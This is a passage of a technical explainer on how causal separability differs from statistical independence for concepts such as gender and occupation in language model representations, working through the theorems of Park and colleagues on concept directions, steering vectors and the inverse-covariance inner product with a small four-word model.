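# Causal separability and statistical independence of concepts in language model representations

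## Two ways in which concepts can be unrelated

Gender and occupation are different concepts, but they are often correlated in text. Nurses in English writing tend to be women and carpenters tend to be men, so a reader who knows only the job can usually guess the gender. Yet a writer can change a nurse from a woman to a man without changing the job, and the description still makes sense.

Whether two concepts count as unrelated depends on the test. Two concepts are *causally separable* if every combination of their values yields a well-defined output, so that each can vary alone. They are *statistically independent* if, in a given body of data, knowing the value of one does not change the probabilities of the other. For example, gender and occupation are causally separable but not statistically independent.

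The distinction matters for research on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn to predict the next word from huge amounts of text. Researchers want to know how a model represents concepts such as gender, language or tense, and whether they can change one without disturbing the others. A model trained on text in which most nurses are women will learn to associate gender with occupation. This does not mean the model has *entangled* the two concepts, which would make it impossible to change one inside the model without also changing how it handles the other.

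### Concepts and counterfactual pairs

The most used definitions in this area come from *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2024). They define a concept as any factor of variation that can change in isolation. Formally, it is a hidden variable that is influenced by the context and influences the output. They consider only concepts with two values and write them with an arrow, as in male⇒female or English⇒French. They also assume that the output determines the concept's value. For example, if the word is "king", the gender is male.

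A *counterfactual pair* consists of two words or texts that differ only in the value of one concept. "King" and "queen" form such a pair for male⇒female, and "king" and "roi" for English⇒French. These two concepts are causally separable because the words "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations of their values. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not causally separable, because no word is both the French and the Russian version of "king".

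Park and colleagues work with single words, but the same test works for phrases such as "male nurse". The test does not depend on how often a combination occurs, so one that appears once in a million texts counts as much as one that appears on every page.

### A worked example

Suppose that a body of text mentions only nurses and carpenters, in these proportions:

| Share of mentions | Nurse | Carpenter | Total |
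|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Man | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Total | 50% | 50% | 100% |

All four combinations of gender and occupation exist, so the two concepts are separable. They are not independent, because that would require every cell to be 25%, the product of its row and column totals, and none is.

We can measure the dependence by scoring a woman as 1 and a man as 0, and a nurse as 1 and a carpenter as 0. Both scores are 1 in 40% of mentions. If the concepts were independent, both would be 1 in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of mentions. The difference, 0.15, is the covariance. Dividing it by the product of the two standard deviations (0.5 each) gives the correlation, 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.6. Someone who guesses "woman" for every nurse and "man" for every carpenter is right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who doesn't know the job.

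If female nurses, male nurses, female carpenters and male carpenters each make up 25% of the people mentioned, gender and job are uncorrelated, and knowing someone's job doesn't help to guess their gender. If half are female nurses and half are male carpenters, the correlation is 1, and knowing the job is enough to guess the gender correctly every time. The concepts are separable in both cases, because a writer can describe a male nurse even if no existing text mentions one.

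Two concepts are *uncorrelated* if their covariance is zero. This is equivalent to independence when both concepts have two values, but weaker when they can have more. For example, suppose sentiment is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a second concept is 1 if the text is emotional (sentiment −1 or 1) and 0 if it is neutral. Their covariance is zero, even though sentiment completely determines the second concept.

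### Independent in which distribution?

The percentages in the table describe one imaginary body of text. Independence is always relative to a distribution like this one, so two concepts can be independent in one distribution and strongly dependent in another. Three distributions matter for language models.

One is running text, where a word counts as often as it occurs. Even here the result depends on what one counts. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) sampled 100,000 documents per occupation from Dolma, the training text of the open language model OLMo, and looked for gendered words in the same sentence as the job title. Only 28 of 220 occupations leaned female, with care work, home management and support services prominent among them. *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?* (Ju, Ulrich and Williams, 2024) counted only adjectives such as "male" or "female" attached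 directly to the job title. On Reddit it found 24,441 mentions of male nurses and 11,889 of female nurses, although women make up 88% of nurses in the United States. On Wikipedia it found 349 mentions of male nurses and 480 of female nurses.

The Reddit figures reverse the sign of the correlation in the table. When an adjective states the person's gender, 41% of carpenters are female, compared with 33% of nurses. But only about 1.5% of all mentions of nurses on Reddit include such an adjective, so this count depends at least as much on when people state a gender as on who does the job.

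The second distribution is the model's vocabulary with each word counted once. A language model picks its output from a fixed list of words and word pieces, about 32,000 of them in LLaMA-2, the model that Park and colleagues studied. "The" counts no more than "carpenter" in this list, however often each appears in the training text. Park and colleagues assume that separable concepts are roughly independent across this vocabulary, so learning that a randomly drawn word is French would barely help you guess whether it refers to a man or a woman. They limit this assumption to the vocabulary and note that separable concepts may well be correlated in words drawn from natural text.

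Finally, there are the model's predictions in a particular context. *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models* (Wang, Gui et al., 2023) treats each prompt as setting its own distribution over concepts. In its experiments with an image generator, the prompt "a person" produced images of both men and women, but "a portrait of a mathematician" almost always produced images of men.

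Recent systems also tend to portray nurses as women. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had OLMo 3 write about workers whose gender the prompt didn't specify. Relative to artists, the odds of a female character were 7.4 times as high for nurses and 0.006 times as high for carpenters. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a love story about a nurse. The nurse was female by default, and sometimes even when the opening referred to the nurse and "his partner". Six image generators tested in *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) drew every nurse as a woman.

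These results describe correlations across contexts, not within one. Once the prompt has fixed the job, occupation no longer varies, so gender and occupation are trivially independent, even if one gender is much more likely. The dependence appears only across prompts about different jobs, such as nursing and carpentry. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) describes the context as a common cause of both the part of the model's internal vector that carries a concept and the part that carries everything else, which makes the two parts statistically dependent across contexts.

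### Each criterion without the other

Two concepts are usually separable but not independent, as with the nurses and carpenters. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) gives another example from photographs, where cows mostly stand on grass and camels on sand, but a cow on sand is possible.

Independence without separability is harder to find. Roth and colleagues point out that if two concepts are independent, every value of one that occurs must also occur with every value of the other that occurs. For example, if half of all texts have property A, half have property B, and the two are independent, then a quarter have both, so having both must be possible. Independence without separability therefore requires data in which some value never occurs.

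The concepts English⇒French and English⇒Russian illustrate the difference between statistical independence and causal separability. We can treat them as two yes-or-no questions, whether a text is French and whether it is Russian. In a library with equal shares of English, French and Russian books, the answers are dependent because a French book cannot be Russian, and their correlation is −0.5. If we remove the Russian books, the second answer is always "no", whether or not a book is French. The concepts are then independent in this library but no more separable than before.

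Concepts can also be statistically independent without being separable under a stricter definition. Wang and colleagues, who introduced an earlier version of causal separability for images, require that the output split into a part that depends only on one concept, a part that depends only on the other, and a remainder that depends on neither. Sex and species fail this test. Male deer have antlers and men do not, so the way a picture shows sex depends on the species. In a collection with equal numbers of pictures of male deer, female deer, men and women, sex and species would be independent but still not separable in this sense. They are separable under Park and colleagues' definition, because all four combinations exist.

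*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) words the definition a third way, calling two concepts separable if intervening on one does not affect the distribution of the other. This can change whether gender and occupation count as separable. Replacing "carpenter" with "nurse" in a prompt to OLMo 3 shifts the likely gender of the character, even though all four descriptions remain available. A claim that two concepts are separable therefore needs to come with a definition. The theorems about orthogonal directions use the one by Park and colleagues.

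### How a model turns vectors into words

All of this has so far concerned words and texts. Inside the model there are only vectors, that is, lists of numbers.

From a context x, such as "Long live the", the model computes a final vector λ(x), the *embedding vector*. For each word y that it can output, it also holds a fixed vector γ(y) of the same length, the *unembedding vector*. The dot product of the two (multiply them entry by entry and add up the results) is the word's score. A rule named softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

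P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

The sign ∝ means that one divides each exponential by the sum over all words, so that the probabilities add up to 1. If there were only three words, with scores 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials would be about 7.4, 2.7 and 1, and the probabilities 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding the same amount to every score would change nothing, because only differences between scores matter. For two words,

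log [P("queen" | x) / P("king" | x)] = λ(x) · (γ("queen") − γ("king"))

The formula holds only for the last step of the computation. Modern models pass a text through many layers before they reach λ, and Lee, Canby and colleagues (*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, 2026) warn that results based on the formula do not automatically carry over to the earlier layers.

The difference γ("queen") − γ("king") thus determines how the model chooses between these two words. If γ("woman") − γ("man") and the differences for other such pairs point the same way, their common direction is the *concept direction* of male⇒female. Park and colleagues estimate it by averaging the differences over many counterfactual pairs. In LLaMA-2, the differences pointed in roughly the same direction for 26 of the 27 concepts they tried, all except the relation between a thing and its parts.

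Whether two concept directions are at right angles depends on the *inner product*, a rule that takes two vectors and returns a number, and that determines lengths and angles. Two vectors are *orthogonal* when their inner product is zero. The most familiar inner product is the dot product, but there are many others of the form uᵀMv, where M is a suitable matrix. For example, (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart under the dot product but orthogonal when the rows of M are (1, −1) and (−1, 2). A *causal inner product* is one that makes the directions of causally separable concepts orthogonal, and Park and colleagues estimate one from the vocabulary.

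A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict a concept from the model's internal vectors. The usual linear probe multiplies each entry of the vector by a learned weight and adds up the results to get the log odds of the concept (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *From Isolation to Entanglement*). If such a probe can tell the concept's values apart, those values are *linearly separable*. Linear separability is unrelated to causal separability, and *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) notes that it does not guarantee a consistent direction along which one could change the concept. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) makes the general point that a successful probe does not show that the model relies on the information when it predicts words. A probe can also learn correlations in its training examples. Park and colleagues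 give the case of French text that is disproportionately about men, where a probe for language could learn to use gender as well.

A *steering vector* is used to change a concept rather than predict it. Adding a multiple c of a vector v to λ changes the score of every word y by c times v · γ(y), the word's *steering score*. If two words have equal steering scores, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same. So for a vector to steer from male to female without changing the language, "queen" must have a higher steering score than "king", but "king" and "roi" must have the same steering score.

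## What the definitions prove about orthogonal directions

Park and colleagues prove from their definitions that a steering vector for gender gives "king" and "roi" equal steering scores, and that the same holds for every concept separable from gender. The algebra is short and easiest to follow in a model small enough to check by hand.

### A model with four words

A hypothetical language has one word each for a male carpenter, a female carpenter, a male nurse and a female nurse, and a model can output only these four words. The model's vectors have two entries. Its inputs are sentences set either in a hospital or on a building site.

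| Word for a | Unembedding vector γ | Hospital, λ = (1.39, 0) | Building site, λ = (−1.39, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male carpenter | (0, 0) | 4% | 64% |
| Female carpenter | (1, 0) | 16% | 16% |
| Male nurse | (1, 1) | 16% | 16% |
| Female nurse | (2, 1) | 64% | 4% |

The number 1.39 is the natural logarithm of 4. In the hospital sentence, the word for a female nurse has twice that score, so its exponential is 16. The other three exponentials are 4, 4 and 1, so the female nurse gets 16/25, or 64%. Adding the probabilities shows that the hospital sentence leads to a woman 80% of the time and to a nurse 80% of the time. For the building site sentence, both figures are 20%.

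Changing the gender from man to woman adds (1, 0) to the word's vector, whatever the job. Changing the job from carpenter to nurse adds (1, 1), whatever the gender. These two vectors are the concept directions, and they are 45 degrees apart under the dot product.

### From word pairs to log odds

Park and colleagues call the concept direction the "unembedding representation" of a concept W. It is a vector γ_W such that, for every counterfactual pair, the difference between the two unembedding vectors is a positive multiple of γ_W. The multiple must be positive because the pairs are ordered, and the difference from "king" to "queen" points in the opposite direction from the difference from "queen" to "king". In real models the differences align only roughly, but the theorems assume exact alignment.

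Theorem 2.2 connects this direction to the model's predictions. For "king" and "queen", the log odds are the difference between the two scores, because the total that softmax divides by cancels in the ratio:

log odds of "queen" over "king" = λ · (γ("queen") − γ("king")) = α (λ · γ_W)

The last step replaces the difference with α times γ_W, where α is a positive number that depends on the pair but not on the context. The log odds are therefore linear in λ, with the same direction for every pair. In the four-word model, α is 1, and the log odds of a woman in the hospital are (1.39, 0) · (1, 0) = 1.39, or odds of 4 to 1.

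The concept direction thus works as a probe without any training on contexts, so it can't pick up correlations such as that between French text and men. For this reason, Park and colleagues suggest it could be seen as an ideal probe.

### Why the steering vector ignores separable concepts

The second representation comes from contexts instead of words. Park and colleagues give the example of "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". The difference between their embedding vectors should be the steering vector for gender if the sentences differ only in gender.

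Their definition makes that condition precise. It covers all pairs of contexts λ₀ and λ₁ for which W = 1 is more likely under λ₁ and, for every concept Z that is separable from W, the probabilities of Z given W are the same under both contexts. If the differences λ₁ − λ₀ are all positive multiples of one vector λ_W, then λ_W is the "embedding representation" of W, or its steering vector. The hospital and the building site are not such a pair, because the probability that a woman is a nurse is 80% in the hospital and 20% at the building site.

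Lemma 2.4 follows from applying Theorem 2.2 to Z. The log odds of Z within a counterfactual pair are α (λ · γ_Z). They must be the same under λ₀ and λ₁, so α (λ₁ − λ₀) · γ_Z is zero. Since α is positive, the steering vector for W has zero dot product with the direction of Z. But the log odds of W must rise, so λ_W · γ_W is positive.

In the four-word model, a steering vector for gender must have zero dot product with (1, 1) and a positive one with (1, 0). Only (1, −1) and its positive multiples meet both conditions, so the direction that changes gender is different from (1, 0), the direction used to read it.

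By Theorem 2.5, adding c λ_W to any embedding vector changes the log odds of Z within a pair by cα (λ_W · γ_Z), which is zero, while the log odds of W rise linearly with c. If we subtract 2.77 × (1, −1) from the hospital vector, the share of women falls from 80% to 20% and the share of nurses stays at 80%. If we instead subtract 2.77 × (1, 0), using the concept direction itself, we get exactly the vector for the building site, and the share of nurses also falls to 20%.

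The theorem concerns only the odds within a pair of words, so steering can still change the probabilities of other words. Suppose the model has a fifth word, "visitor", with the vector (−1, 1). In the hospital context, its probability is about 1%. The correct steering away from female raises it to 91%, leaving 9% for the four job words combined. The odds of a nurse over a carpenter are still 4 to 1, so Theorem 2.5 holds even though the edit isn't clean.

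*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026), by the three researchers who proved the theorem and a new co-author, addresses this problem. They point out that constant differences between scores do not guarantee stable probabilities. Their alternative, dual steering, starts from a probe. Among all embedding vectors with the desired probe value, it picks the one whose output distribution is closest to the original. They prove that this also disturbs everything other than W as little as possible, if the probe is perfect and the predictions factorise. Predictions factorise when, within a given context, the split between male and female is the same for "father" and "mother" as for every other such pair. They acknowledge that this may not hold in practice.

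### One inner product for both representations

Prompts that differ in exactly one concept are hard to find, but word pairs are easy to list. Theorem 3.2 makes it possible to compute the steering vector from word pairs.

A causal inner product uᵀMv is one under which the directions of separable concepts are orthogonal. The vector Mγ_W therefore has zero dot product with the direction of every concept separable from W and a positive dot product with γ_W, which are the two conditions of Lemma 2.4. Suppose the vectors have d entries and there are d − 1 concepts separable from W whose directions, together with γ_W, are linearly independent. Then all vectors that meet the first condition lie on one line, and the second condition determines which way along that line the vector points. So Mγ_W must be the steering vector, up to its length.

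For the four-word model, M is the matrix from the earlier example, with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). Multiplying it by (1, 0) gives (1, −1), which is the steering vector found above.

The requirement of d − 1 separable concepts is demanding. In LLaMA-2, d is 4,096, so every concept would need 4,095 others that are separable from it. Park and colleagues examined 27 concepts. The theorem describes an idealised model with very many concepts, and experiments have to show how well it applies to a real one.

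### Where frequencies do and do not enter

No step in these proofs uses the frequency of any combination in text. In the four-word model, concepts that are orthogonal under a causal inner product can still be correlated. If hospital and building-site sentences are equally common, the words for female nurses and male carpenters each make up 34% of the model's output, and the other two words 16% each. The correlation between gender and job is then 0.36. If all sentences came from hospitals, it would be zero. The word vectors, the steering vectors and the matrix M are the same in both cases. Replacing 1.39 with a large enough number in both contexts would bring the correlation arbitrarily close to 1 without changing the word vectors.

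There is a catch, however, which concerns the predictions within one context. If gender and job both have exact concept directions, the vectors of the four words form a parallelogram. (Park and colleagues allow the factor α to differ between "king"/"queen" and "roi"/"reine", but in an exact parallelogram it cannot.) The scores of the female nurse and the male carpenter then add up to the same number as the scores of the other two words. In terms of probabilities,

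P(female nurse) × P(male carpenter) = P(male nurse) × P(female carpenter)

In the hospital context, this equation is 64% × 4% = 16% × 16%. It is the condition for independence in a table with two rows and two columns, so among those four words, gender and job are independent within every context, however strongly they are correlated across contexts. A model with exact directions could produce a split of 40%, 10%, 10% and 40% when its predictions are averaged over contexts, but never in a single context. Real models can predict such a split in a single context because their directions are only approximate.

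The definitions therefore rely on some assumptions about statistics. The proofs also assume that concept directions exist, and the statistics of text may well explain why they do. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) builds on earlier work arguing that the "king" − "man" + "woman" = "queen" pattern must arise if attributes such as gender control which words appear near each other.

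They study hierarchies such as organism, animal, bird. They observe that words appear together less often the farther apart they are in such a hierarchy, and that the decline is roughly exponential. From this alone they prove that the main axes of variation in simple word embeddings first separate broad branches, such as plants and animals, and then finer ones, such as birds and fish. They found the same pattern in the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google. On their account, the approximate orthogonality in such hierarchies is a by-product of which words occur together. That doesn't contradict the theorems, which describe what follows if the directions exist.

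### How much orthogonality says by itself

Much of the claim that "gender and language are orthogonal" reflects the choice of inner product, the rule used to measure angles, rather than a discovery about the model.

Let the columns of a matrix G be any d linearly independent directions, whatever they stand for, and let M = (GGᵀ)⁻¹. Then GᵀMG is the identity matrix, so under the inner product defined by M, every direction has length 1 and is orthogonal to all the others. If there are fewer than d directions, arbitrary vectors can fill the remaining columns as long as the set stays independent. For the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1), M has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2) used above.

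The recipe doesn't require the concepts to be separable. It works just as well for English⇒French and English⇒Russian, or for the differences between randomly chosen words, as long as the directions are linearly independent.

Training doesn't determine whether concept directions are orthogonal either. Park and colleagues show that multiplying all unembedding vectors by an invertible matrix A, and all embedding vectors by the inverse of its transpose, changes no predictions. It can, however, change the angles between concept directions. The gender and job directions can therefore be 45 degrees apart in one model and 90 degrees apart in another that makes the same predictions on every text.

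This transformation does not change the dot product between a steering vector and a concept direction, because A cancels. The zero in Lemma 2.4 is therefore a fact about the model's behavior, namely that adding this steering vector does not change those odds. A zero inner product between two concept directions is a fact about the model only if something other than those directions has fixed the inner product.

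An inner product on vectors with 4,096 entries has about 8.4 million free parameters, while the 27 concepts of Park and colleagues form only 351 pairs. Even if all of these pairs were separable, it would be easy to fit an inner product that makes every pair orthogonal, so finding one would mean very little.

The claim has more content if one inner product, chosen without looking at the concept pairs, makes many of them orthogonal. This is why Park and colleagues estimate theirs from the whole vocabulary, using an extra assumption about randomly drawn words. The claim also has content if the inner product predicts the effects of steering. Steering with Mγ_W should not change the odds between "king" and "roi", even if neither word was used to determine M, and an experiment could show that it does.

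Even then, near-orthogonality needs a baseline, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal. Lee and colleagues also cite a finding that whitening can make random vectors unrelated to separable concepts nearly orthogonal.

Orthogonality also does not imply separability. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to hierarchies, where moving from bird to fish should leave the probability of an animal unchanged. In the extended theory, the direction from bird to fish is orthogonal to the direction for "animal". But the two concepts are not separable in the original sense, because every bird is an animal.

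### Three definitions of causal separability

The theorems assume that W and Z are separable, but the three definitions of "separable" give different results for some of the cases of most interest here.

Wang and colleagues require that the output split into separate parts and that these parts can be recovered from the finished image. They need the second requirement to prove that their representation of a prompt is a sum of one term per concept. That result covers only prompts under which the two concepts are independent, for instance because the prompt fixes one of them. Sex and species don't meet the requirements because a deer's antlers depend on both, and the group's image-editing method also failed on this pair.

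*When Language Representations Interact* defines two concepts as separable if setting one doesn't change the distribution of the other, whereas Park and colleagues' definition involves setting both. Suppose that schools and employers treat girls and boys differently, so that gender influences occupation. Changing a child's gender at birth would then change the probability that the child becomes a nurse, so gender and occupation would not be separable under the first definition. They would still be separable under Park and colleagues' definition, regardless of what leads people into these jobs.

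| Definition | Sex and species | Gender and occupation in society |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: the output splits into parts | Fails | Holds for phrases such as "male nurse" |
| Park and colleagues: every combination is well defined | Holds | Holds |
| *When Language Representations Interact*: changing one leaves the other's distribution alone | Holds, if species does not affect the sex ratio | Fails, if gender influences occupation |

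The entry for phrases in the first row depends on the wording. The word "male" marks gender in both "male nurse" and "male carpenter". But "actress" and "male nurse" mark gender differently, much as the signs of sex differ between deer and humans.

The third definition can also give different answers for the same two concepts, depending on whether one edits a text or changes the world. Changing "he" to "she" in a finished biography leaves the person's job as it was, but changing the person's gender at birth might have led to a different job.

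The condition on contexts in Park and colleagues' proofs keeps the probability of Z *given* W fixed, but the overall probability of Z can still change. Suppose that 80% of women and 20% of men are nurses, and that the share of women rises from 50% to 90%. The share of nurses then rises from 50% to 74%, although neither conditional probability has changed. An exact parallelogram rules this out among four words in one context, but it can happen in a real model. A steering vector could then satisfy the condition and still shift the distribution of jobs.

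The literature does not always apply the definitions strictly. *When Language Representations Interact* treats Italian⇒Portuguese as separable from French⇒Spanish because the two pairs share no language. But strict separability requires every combination of the two concepts' values to be well defined, and a word that has to be both French and Italian is no better defined than one that has to be both French and Russian, so the two concepts are not separable.

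### Do single words cover gender and occupation?

The four-word model needs an invented vocabulary because English has "actor" and "actress", but no pair of single words for a male and a female nurse.

The theory assumes that the output word determines the value of each concept, but "nurse" doesn't determine gender, even if readers strongly associate the word with one gender. So in a single-word theory, gender has no value for most English job titles, and there is no difference vector from a male nurse to a female nurse to compare with the one from "actor" to "actress".

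The model's vocabulary further limits the choice of word pairs. A word has its own unembedding vector only if it is a single token. LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so Park and colleagues could not use it, and ended up with 11 pairs for male⇒female. Short words can also be pieces of longer ones, as the French word "est" is of "estuary", and this overlap adds noise to the directions.

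A second difficulty is that occupation has many values, while the theorems cover only concepts with two. One could study nurse⇒carpenter on its own, using pairs such as "nurse" and "carpenter" or "nursing" and "carpentry", but there are only a few such pairs for any two jobs. Also, nurse⇒carpenter is not separable from nurse⇒teacher, for the same reason that English⇒French is not separable from English⇒Russian.

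The extension to hierarchies by Park, Choe and colleagues helps with this. It represents a single feature, such as being an animal, as a vector without needing an opposite. A concept with several values becomes a polytope, a solid shape with one corner per value, so occupation could have a corner for each job. However, *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) notes that the method still needs each item to be a single entry in the vocabulary, so it can't handle a fact about someone's occupation such as Babe Ruth being a baseball player.

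Much of the research on gender and jobs avoids double-barrelled words. It puts the job in the prompt, as in "The nurse said that", and measures gender by whether the next word is "he" or "she". Theorem 2.2 applies here, and the log odds of "she" over "he" are linear in λ. But occupation is now a property of the prompt, and none of the theorems prevents λ from pointing further towards "she" after "nurse" than after "carpenter". The model can therefore still associate nurses with women when the two concept directions are orthogonal, as the four-word model does in the hospital example.

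Lee and colleagues also point out that "gender" refers to different concepts in different studies. Park and colleagues use it for the difference between nouns such as "king" and "queen", while another well-known study uses it for gender bias in sentences such as "I asked the nurse a question, and". So evidence that one of these concepts has a linear direction is not evidence about the other.

Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, tried to avoid using word pairs. They object that no pair of words captures a concept such as truthfulness, since "The earth is flat" is untrue but no single word in it is. They also note that a pair can be ambiguous. "King" and "queen" differ in gender, first letter, and rank in a deck of cards.

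Their method starts from pairs of *prompts*, one expressing the concept and the other its opposite. It takes the difference between the model's internal vectors for each pair, scales each difference to the same length and adds them up. If the differences scatter evenly around one true direction (a von Mises–Fisher distribution, roughly a bell curve on a sphere), the sum gives the maximum likelihood estimate of that direction, which is the one that makes the observed differences most probable. One can measure the lengths with the ordinary dot product or after whitening. For truthfulness and for utility (which of two scenarios is more pleasant), the two choices gave almost the same direction in the LLaMA-2 chat models.

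The method performed reasonably well. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, its directions picked out the true answer 62.3% of the time on average across three LLaMA-2 models, compared with 60.7% for principal component analysis, an older method. Nguyen and Leng also repeated Park and colleagues' steering test on 15 prompts that call for the word "king". Their male⇒female vector raised the odds of "queen", and their French⇒Spanish vector had little effect on gender or capitalisation. The vectors from principal component analysis moved gender and capitalisation the wrong way. However, Nguyen and Leng used Park and colleagues' lists of word pairs as prompts for this test, so it doesn't show that steering a concept without word pairs, such as truthfulness, leaves other concepts unchanged.

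Nguyen and Leng's more flexible method drops both the word pairs and the definition of causal separability, so it no longer requires everything except the target to stay fixed. Their estimate is the average difference between the prompts, including any differences in other concepts. If someone applied the method to the four-word model and used hospital and building-site sentences as examples of female and male, every difference would be a multiple of (1, 0). The estimate would fit the data perfectly, but steering with it would change the job as much as the gender. Prompts that vary the gender and keep the job fixed would avoid this, but the person choosing them has to know in advance which other concepts to hold fixed.

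## What the vocabulary covariance adds, and what zero correlation means

The theorems describe what a causal inner product would do but don't construct one. In principle, a researcher could estimate the directions of thousands of concepts and solve for a matrix M that makes every separable pair orthogonal. Park and colleagues consider this infeasible because it takes so many concepts and each direction is hard to estimate. They instead compute M from the model's vocabulary, which requires a statistical assumption.

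### From separable concepts to a covariance matrix

Every word in the vocabulary has a steering score for every concept. Even "the" has a score for male⇒female, although it has no gender. Under Assumption 3.3, if W and Z are causally separable and a word is drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary, then its steering scores for W and Z are independent.

This assumption formalizes the idea that knowing a random word's language barely helps you predict its gender, and it does not extend to running text. Park and colleagues note in a footnote that the theorem that relies on it requires only that the scores be uncorrelated, not independent.

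They don't prove the assumption, but if it holds, it connects separability, which depends on which combinations make sense, to something one can compute from the model's weights.

The computation uses the covariance matrix of the word vectors, Cov(γ). For vectors with d entries, this is a d-by-d table of the variance of each entry across the vocabulary and the covariance of each pair of entries. For any fixed vectors a and b, the covariance of the scores a · γ and b · γ is aᵀCov(γ)b.

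Theorem 3.4 starts from d concepts that are all separable from one another and whose directions are linearly independent. Suppose that a causal inner product uᵀMv exists. Scale each direction so that it has length 1 under M, and let the results be the columns of a matrix G. Since the directions are orthogonal under M,

GᵀMG = I

where I is the identity matrix. Each steering vector is M times the concept direction, so the columns of MG are the steering vectors, and the covariances of all their scores are the entries of

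(MG)ᵀ Cov(γ) (MG)

By the assumption, every entry off the diagonal is zero. Call this diagonal matrix D⁻¹. The first equation implies that (MG)ᵀ is the inverse of G, and substituting this and inverting both sides gives

GᵀCov(γ)⁻¹G = D

The inverse of the covariance matrix also makes all d directions orthogonal, and anyone who has the model's weights can compute it. If D = I, then M = Cov(γ)⁻¹, which is the inner product that Park and colleagues use.

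The recipe works in the four-word model, where the words have the vectors (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1). If each word counts once, the first entry has variance 0.5, the second has variance 0.25, and their covariance is 0.25. The inverse of this covariance matrix has the rows (4, −4) and (−4, 8). This is four times the M that made gender and job orthogonal before, and multiplying by four doesn't change any angles, so they are orthogonal here too. The calculation didn't use which differences stand for gender and which for job.

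D is a free choice because a symmetric d-by-d matrix has d(d + 1)/2 free entries, and making d directions orthogonal fixes only d(d − 1)/2 of them. The remaining d (4,096 in LLaMA-2) correspond to the lengths of the concept directions. For example, the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1.25) also makes gender and job orthogonal in the four-word model, but it makes a change of job half as long as a change of gender. This changes the angles between directions that mix the two concepts. The steps from male carpenter to female nurse and from male nurse to female carpenter are at right angles under Cov(γ)⁻¹, but only about 53 degrees apart under the other matrix.

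Setting D = I gives the steering scores of all d concepts the same variance across the vocabulary. This convention is practical because any other choice, apart from rescaling the whole matrix, would require knowing the d directions, and Park and colleagues wanted to avoid that.

### The inner product is a correlation coefficient

With M = Cov(γ)⁻¹, the steering vectors are λ_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W and λ_Z = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_Z. The covariance of their scores over the vocabulary is

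λ_WᵀCov(γ)λ_Z = γ_WᵀCov(γ)⁻¹Cov(γ)Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_Z = γ_WᵀCov(γ)⁻¹γ_Z

The right-hand side is the inner product of the two concept directions. If Z is the same concept as W, the squared length of a direction is the variance of its steering score. Nguyen and Leng's formula for the length of a steering vector in this geometry is likewise the standard deviation of its scores over the vocabulary.

If both directions have length 1, as in Park and colleagues' measurements, both scores have a standard deviation of 1, so the inner product equals the correlation between the scores. An inner product of 0.3 means that the two scores have a correlation of 0.3 across the 32,000 vocabulary entries. This correlation has no sampling error, because the vocabulary is the whole population.

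One can also see this by whitening the vocabulary, that is, by changing coordinates so that the word vectors have equal variance in every direction and no correlation between coordinates. The ordinary dot product of two directions in the new coordinates equals their inverse-covariance inner product in the old ones. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) accordingly treats whitening as a choice of metric. For the four-word model, one such change of coordinates puts the words at the corners of a square:

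| Word for a | Gender coordinate | Job coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Male carpenter | −1 | −1 |
| Female carpenter | 1 | −1 |
| Male nurse | −1 | 1 |
| Female nurse | 1 | 1 |

The identity changes how much we can learn from a check in Appendix D.6 of Park and colleagues' paper. To verify that their inner product meets the condition in the assumption, they plotted the steering scores of every vocabulary entry for two pairs of concepts. The scores for male⇒female and English⇒French were uncorrelated. The scores for two verb changes, from "add" to "adds" and from "add" to "adding", were correlated, as expected for concepts that aren't separable.

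The correlation in each plot is the inner product of the two directions plotted, and the paper's heatmap of inner products already shows its absolute value. The plots would therefore agree with the heatmap in any model, even one with random word vectors, so they are not further evidence that separable concepts are uncorrelated. They are a useful test of the code, and the shape of the cloud of points could reveal kinds of dependence that a correlation misses.

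Similar slips occur elsewhere in work on whitening. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) examines published statistics on the lengths of whitened vectors. If the covariance is computed from the same vectors being whitened, their mean squared length after whitening always equals the number of dimensions. The average length therefore determines the spread of the lengths, so agreement between the two would occur with any data.

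The identity also applies to some steering tests. Adding c times λ_W to a context's vector changes the log odds within a word pair by c times the dot product of λ_W with the difference between the two word vectors. Averaged over the pairs used to estimate the direction of Z, this change is proportional to the same inner product, γ_WᵀCov(γ)⁻¹γ_Z. Measuring the effect on word pairs outside that list, or on the probabilities of other words, is a real test.

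The sizes of the inner products still have to be measured. The scores for gender and for French are nearly uncorrelated in LLaMA-2, which algebra alone does not guarantee. However, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that whitening makes most directions nearly orthogonal even if the word vectors are random.

### Uncorrelated scores can still be dependent

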